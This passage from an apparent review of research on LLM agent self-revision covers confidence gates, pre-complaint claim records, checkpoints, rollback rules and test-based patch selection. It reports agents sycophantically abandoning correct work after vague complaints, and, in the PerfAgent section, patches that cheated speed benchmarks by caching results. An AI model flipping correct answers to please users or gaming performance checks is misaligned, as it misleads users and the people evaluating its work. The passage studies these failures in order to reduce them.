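Jin and colleagues also report that 92.6% of answers were right when the network was confident enough to stop, meaning that at least half of its votes were to stop. This happened on 94 of 120 problems, using a variant that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Accuracy on those 94 problems ranged from 100% on AIME 2024 to 80% on HMMT. The 92.6% figure may be too high, because the 120 problems appear to include some that supplied training data for the network.

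Even if the network is usually right when it stops, it may still send many correct answers back for revision. Jin and colleagues describe these extra rounds as harmless, but that is true only if the answer is still correct afterward.

A model can also react to low confidence before it has finished an answer. *Reflective Confidence* (Zeng, Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a system that paused Qwen3-8B when its average confidence over recent tokens fell below a threshold, then asked it to look for a mistake. Using 16 chains per problem on AIME 2025, the system got 83.3% right, compared with 76.7% when it rewrote from the last sentence and 73.3% when it abandoned the chain. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 6.6-point advantage over rewriting is two problems. All three versions paused at the same signal, so the test shows that reflection was a better response to the signal, but not whether the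 pauses came at the right moments.

### Tests with too few errors

A confidence signal can rank answers almost perfectly without improving them. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) tested a gate on a small model doing simulated household tasks. The gate reworded the prompt three times and checked whether the model still proposed the same action. If fewer than half of the replies agreed, the gate replaced the action with a new sample. The agreement scores had an AUROC of 0.99, but the model completed the same 11 of 30 tasks as it had without the gate and used more than four times as many calls.

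Sethi writes the benefit of each revision as er − (1 − e)h, where e is the share of revised answers that were wrong, r is the share of those that revision corrects, and h is the share of revised right answers that revision makes wrong. With a perfect signal, e is 1, but the gate still achieves nothing if every replacement is also wrong, because r is then 0. In the worked example, 60 of the 250 revised answers were wrong, and the benefit is about 0.046, or one extra right answer for every 22 revisions. The gate is worthwhile in that example only if a revision costs less than 4.6% of the value of a right answer.

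A larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made too few errors for the test to detect a benefit from gating. It answered 56 of 60 GSM8K problems correctly, which left four to fix. Even if a gate fixed all four and never changed a right answer, the p-value would be 0.125. The standard test for paired results would need at least six such corrections to reach significance at the 5% level.

The gates also hardly ever fired. Three of the systems could replace an answer when agreement was low, but none did on any of the 60 problems. All three still scored one problem higher than the model alone. That problem was the only one on which the model had given different answers to identical requests, so the gain was probably random variation. Without a record of how often each gate fired, readers might have credited the gates with the gain.

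Sethi recommends counting the initial errors before running such a test, reporting how often the gate fires, and comparing it with simple resampling at the same cost. Testing a strong agent requires many tasks. At 95% accuracy and a 35% recovery rate, a perfect gate would need about 340 tasks to make six corrections on average. The more realistic gate in the worked example fixes 21 answers and breaks nine or ten in 2,000 tasks. The p-value is 0.04 if it breaks nine and 0.07 if it breaks ten, so even a test of that size might not show that the gate works.

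## Keeping checked work safe during revision

Instead of using a gate, an agent can revise first and then apply an acceptance rule to the new version. Suppose the rule accepts a share u of the recoveries and a share v of the harmful flips. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)ru − ahv

The agent in the earlier example, which starts at 95% accuracy, loses 3 points if it accepts every revision. If it instead uses a rule that accepts 90% of the recoveries and 10% of the flips, it gains 1.1 points. If the rule accepted more than a third of the flips, accuracy would fall below 95%.

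Because such a rule has to tell right drafts from wrong ones, each safeguard needs evidence about the work, and that evidence can be wrong:

| Safeguard | What it needs | What happens if the evidence is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Record of earlier checks | Checks made before the feedback arrives | The agent defends a mistake |
| Checkpoint | A sign that the saved version works | The agent restores a broken version |
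| Agreement or error score | Several samples, or several models | A shared mistake looks like confirmation |
| Regression tests | Tests that cover the changed behaviour | Damage gets through, or a good change is lost |

### A record made before the complaint

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, October 2026) describes a method developed at Google. Before the agent reads the user's next message, it privately lists the main claims its work depends on. It gives each claim a confidence from 0 to 1 and notes the evidence, such as a passing test, or that it hasn't checked the claim. A claim counts as strong if its confidence is at least 0.5.

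In one session, a simulated user asked for a new class in httpx, a Python library for making web requests. The class had to preserve cookies during a login. The agent's code passed all 153 hidden tests. The user then wrote, "The cookie handling in DigestAuthWithCookies doesn't seem right. Redo it."

Without a record, the agent apologised, rewrote the file and broke three tests. With a record, it had listed the cookie handling at 0.95 confidence and cited a test it had run, so it kept the code and asked which case failed. The first row below describes that response, and the other rows apply the method's rules to invented variations:

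| Agent's record | User's complaint | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, test passed | "Redo it" | Keep the code and ask which case failed |
| 0.95, test passed | Names a login that loses its cookie | Run that case and edit only if it fails |
| 0.3 on several claims, untested | "Redo it" | Ask which behaviour is wrong before editing |
| 0.3, untested | Names a login that loses its cookie | Fix the cookie handling and leave the rest alone |

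### Complaints that name no fault

Bui tested five Gemini models on eight benchmarks covering coding, professional reports, finance and academic questions. In the patch-review test, agents judged whether a patch met each requirement, then judged again after receiving a complaint that didn't identify any fault. The code stayed the same, so a harmful flip in this test was a change of verdict.

On SWE-Together, a benchmark of interactive coding sessions, the record and its rules lowered the rate of harmful flips to zero for both the weakest model (from 28.4%) and the strongest (from 8.9%). Across this benchmark and a similar one, flips fell from 744 of 6,074 verdicts to 1 of 6,130.

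Without the record, a bare complaint lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether or not the requirement was met, so it did not help them find real faults. The strongest models lost more confidence in the requirements that were met than in those that were not.

The near-zero rates partly follow from the test's design. The test counted only requirements that the agent had already judged to be met, and every complaint was vague. The rules require the agent to keep strong claims after a vague complaint, so an agent that followed them would hardly ever flip a judgment.

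Reviewing reports was a harder test. Each model received mistaken objections to 15 good reports and valid corrections to 5 flawed ones. These are the totals for all five models:

| Method | Good reports spoiled | Flawed reports fixed | Reports that passed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 58% |
| Record written after reading the feedback | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 65% |
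| Record written before, without confidence values | 32 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 66% |
| Full method | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 89% |

Agents that wrote the same record after reading the feedback achieved less than a quarter of the gain. Bui attributes this to agents writing records that agree with the complaint. The strongest model did slightly worse with the full method. It kept all 15 good reports without a record but spoiled one of them with one.

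Bui reports that neither the rules nor the record worked without the other. However, much of the benefit doesn't require a record. A simpler instruction to stand firm unless the user gave new evidence, used alone, removed 62–93% of the harmful flips in patch review, depending on the model and benchmark. In a second run of the report test, it reduced the number of spoiled reports from 35 to 4, and the full method reduced it to zero.

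### What happens to valid corrections

Bui tested whether the record makes agents ignore real mistakes by giving four models hints about answers to Humanity's Last Exam. Half of the 476 hints challenged a right answer, and half pointed out a real error. Bui averaged the rate at which models resisted mistaken hints and the rate at which they accepted valid ones. The record raised this average by 5.7 to 7.4 points, but the result was only 0.2 to 3.0 points higher than with the simple instruction to stand firm.

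The results on SycEval questions were less favourable. The published figures imply that the record made all five models accept fewer valid corrections:

| Model | Harm rate | Valid corrections accepted | Share of complaints that must be mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 17.3% → 8.3% | 74% → 63% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.4% → 5.4% | 64% → 46% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10.8% → 5.8% | 69% → 52% | 77% |
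| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.9% → 6.4% | 61% → 55% | 48% |
| Gemini 4.0 Argon | 8.5% → 3.6% | 44% → 35% | 63% |

The last column shows what share of complaints must be mistaken before the method helps more than it harms, if both kinds of error are equally bad. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the record prevents 4.0 harmful flips per 100 mistaken complaints but loses 18.4 corrections per 100 valid complaints. It therefore helps only if more than 18.4/(18.4 + 4.0), or 82%, of complaints are mistaken, and real users may well be mistaken less often than that.

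Recording claims did the most harm on financial questions. The four smaller models often began with a wrong calculation, and more than 70% of the replies contained a useful hint. When their claims were recorded first, the share of tasks they passed fell from 66–74% to 20–52%, because they defended their wrong calculations. The strongest model made better first calculations, and its pass rate fell only from 86% to 84%.

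### Records during and after coding

A record made while code is unfinished can cause a similar problem. In coding sessions with mistaken complaints, the full method reduced unnecessary edits for four of the five models. Gemini 3.8 Flash edited its code after 50% of these complaints, down from 80%. It also completed 14 of 20 tasks, up from 11, although that gain could be due to chance. But the three smaller models completed fewer tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's completion rate fell from 45% to 20%.

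Bui then mixed mistaken complaints with valid bug reports and tried a version that wrote a record only when the agent's overall confidence was below 0.9. These are the totals for four models:

| Method | Tasks completed | Valid bug reports resolved | Runs with a recurring bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 35 of 80 | 25 of 45 | 13 of 80 |
| Record before every reply | 22 of 80 | 18 of 46 | 3 of 80 |
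| Record only when unsure | 29 of 80 | 18 of 39 | 3 of 80 |

The selective version's records were 85% shorter than the full version's, and it helped Gemini 3.8 Flash resolve 17 of 23 valid bug reports instead of 12. But across the four models, agents without a record completed the most tasks.

Records worked better after agents had finished and tested their patches. A reviewer challenged one requirement, and hidden tests determined whether the challenge was valid. Harmful flips after mistaken challenges fell for all four models, and dropped from 16.7% to zero for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Final success rates rose for three models but fell from 40.7% to 32.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. All four models also more often made no edit after a valid bug report. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, this rose from 4 of 24 reports to 10 of 26.

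An agent can also record a complaint as if it were evidence. In one session, an agent had met all six goals and left its work unchanged after a vague complaint. In its next record, it cited that complaint as evidence that the code needed revision. When another complaint arrived, the agent rewrote the code, and the new version met only one of the six goals. Recording the source of each piece of evidence would help only if the agent treated complaints differently from test results.

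### Checkpoints and agreement between models

A checkpoint saves the work so an agent can return to an earlier version after a bad edit. In one of Bui's tests without user feedback, Gemini 4.0 Argon solved 19 of 30 coding tasks when it saved its work as it went, compared with 16 when it didn't. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.45).

Choosing which version to keep is harder. Kim and colleagues recovered the five correct patches that agents had provably destroyed, but they used the reference patch to find them, and an agent working on a new bug doesn't have one.

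Kim and colleagues propose saving an edit once it passes the project's existing tests. However, a wrong patch can also pass those tests. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, returning to the last patch that had passed the agent's own tests barely improved the results.

Kim and colleagues also tested an intervention that needs no reference patch, although it doesn't restore earlier work. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that at least three of six other models had opened for the same task, the system told it that the file was relevant. GPT-5's success rate on 500 tasks rose from 66.0% to 69.0% (p = 0.08), with 39 tasks newly solved and 24 newly failed.

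The reference patch changed only 52.4% of the files that the agreement method selected, so the system often confirmed the wrong file. When the system used the reference patch to choose the files, the gain was 4.6 points. The agreement method also requires runs from other models on the same task, which adds cost, and it has been tried with only one model and one agent framework.

### Rolling back when an error score rises

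Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, use a model's own signs of doubt to decide when to restore an earlier answer. Their error score combines three checks:

score = 0.4 × disagreement + 0.35 × doubt + 0.25 × broken step

Disagreement is the share of five fresh answers that differ from the most common one. Doubt is based on the model's confidence in its least certain step. The last term is 1 if the model finds a step that doesn't follow from the one before, and 0 otherwise.

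In one example, a shop takes 20% off a price and then 15% off the reduced price. The model added the two discounts and answered 35%. Three of its five fresh answers agreed, its lowest confidence was 35 out of 100, and it found a broken step. The score was therefore 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25, or 0.64. The model then revised its answer to the correct total of 32%.

After each revision, the system recalculates the score. It restores the previous answer if the score has risen by more than 0.1, and it stops and returns the new answer if the score has changed by less than 0.05 in either direction. A harmful revision can therefore survive if it raises the score only slightly, or if the score falls because the model is confident in its new mistake.

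Wu and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks. It raised accuracy from 58.4% without correction to 79.8%. The best earlier method, Chain-of-Verification, which has the model answer questions that check its draft, reached 73.6%. Removing the rollback rule lowered the system's accuracy to 77.1%. The full system averaged 14.7 model calls per task, compared with 6.2 for Chain-of-Verification.

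They also report 41% less "overshoot", meaning revisions that make an answer worse. But they measure overshoot with the same error score that triggers the rollback, so this figure doesn't count harmful flips. The accuracy results give a better estimate. The system fixed 68.7% of the wrong answers, which would have added 28.6 points if no right answers had changed. Accuracy rose by only 21.4 points, so harmful flips must have removed the other 7.2.

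That is a harm rate of about 12%. The same calculation for Chain-of-Verification gives about 15.5%, if both methods started with the same accuracy. The real reduction in harmful flips was therefore about a fifth.

### Keeping the best version that passes its tests

Tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them when an agent has to make existing code run faster without changing what it does. The agent submits up to five patches. After each one, the system rebuilds the project, tests the affected code, and reports any failures to the agent. At the end, the system keeps the fastest correct patch, even if the agent submitted a slower one later.

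Running only the relevant tests makes frequent checking practical. On GSO, one of the two benchmarks, the system ran 66–99% fewer tests than the full set. In one GSO task, the fourth patch made the code 5.87 times as fast as the original and the fifth made it 5.85 times as fast, so the system kept the fourth. That difference could be timing noise. Keeping the earlier patch matters more when a later one is much slower or breaks something.

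Deng and colleagues varied the feedback that GPT-5.1 received between attempts. A profiler shows which parts of a program take the most time. Expert-level patches had to be correct and achieve at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up without cheating. Each cell gives the result on GSO, then on the second benchmark, SWE-fficiency-Lite:

| Feedback | Correct patches | Expert-level patches |
|---|---|---|
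| Running time | 91.2% / 80% | 29.4% / 46% |
| Running time and tests | 96.1% / 93% | 20.6% / 46% |
| Running time and profiler | 95.1% / 83% | 34.4% / 57% |
| All three | 96.1% / 90% | 39.2% / 74% |

Giving the agent tests as well as the running time made more patches correct but lowered the share of expert-level patches on GSO. Adding the profiler too produced the highest share of expert-level patches on both benchmarks. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the best patch instead of the last one.

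The rule can fail if the tests miss damage or the timings are misleading. The system chose tests by tracking which Python code they run, so it could miss damage in parts written in C. In an early version of the experiment on SWE-fficiency-Lite, 18 apparently expert-level patches were cheats, most of which stored a result on the first run and reused it. A rule that keeps the fastest patch would favour such cheats. Timing only the first run reduced their number to three.

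### Fewer broken tests, more empty patches

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, give the agent a map of which tests depend on which source files. After an edit, the agent looks up the tests at risk, runs them and tries to fix any failures before it submits the patch. They tested this with a small version of Qwen3-Coder on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified:

| Result | No extra help | Told to write tests first | Given the test map |
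|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Issues resolved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Empty patches | 14% | 25% | 26% |

The number of broken tests fell by 407, from 562 to 155, but two issues account for 390 of that drop. In one, the agent's patch broke 12 tests instead of 322. In the other, the agent submitted an empty patch instead of one that broke 80 tests. The share of patches that broke at least one test did not fall.

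The map reduced the damage in a few very bad cases, but the agent left 12 more issues without a patch. It also resolved two fewer issues, which could be chance. In all three setups, no patch that broke existing tests resolved its issue, so this experiment doesn't show that the map protects correct fixes.

Telling the agent to write tests first, without saying which existing tests were at risk, made the damage worse. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions took up space this small model needed for the code, and that the model attempted larger changes. In a second trial, a different model used the map on 25 issues. It submitted fewer empty patches and resolved eight issues instead of six, and neither setup broke any tests.

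### Adding a model judge after the tests

Tests can't settle every case, so some systems add a model's judgement. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter at Google. The filter rejects patches that fail to build or break related tests. A language model then reads the bug report and the original code and writes down what a correct fix should do. In a second call, a model judges the patch against that description.

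This filter raised the share of correct patches among those shown to developers from 11% to 29% on 174 human-reported bugs. Adding a second filter, which skipped bugs the agent seemed unlikely to fix, raised the share to 53% at the strictest setting, but developers then saw patches for fewer bugs.

Cambronero and colleagues warn that the generated description may be wrong. The judge may then reject a correct patch or approve one that fixes the wrong thing. With the filter alone, about 7 in 10 of the patches it accepted were wrong. An agent that took each approval as proof that the patch was correct, and stopped revising it, would preserve many mistakes.
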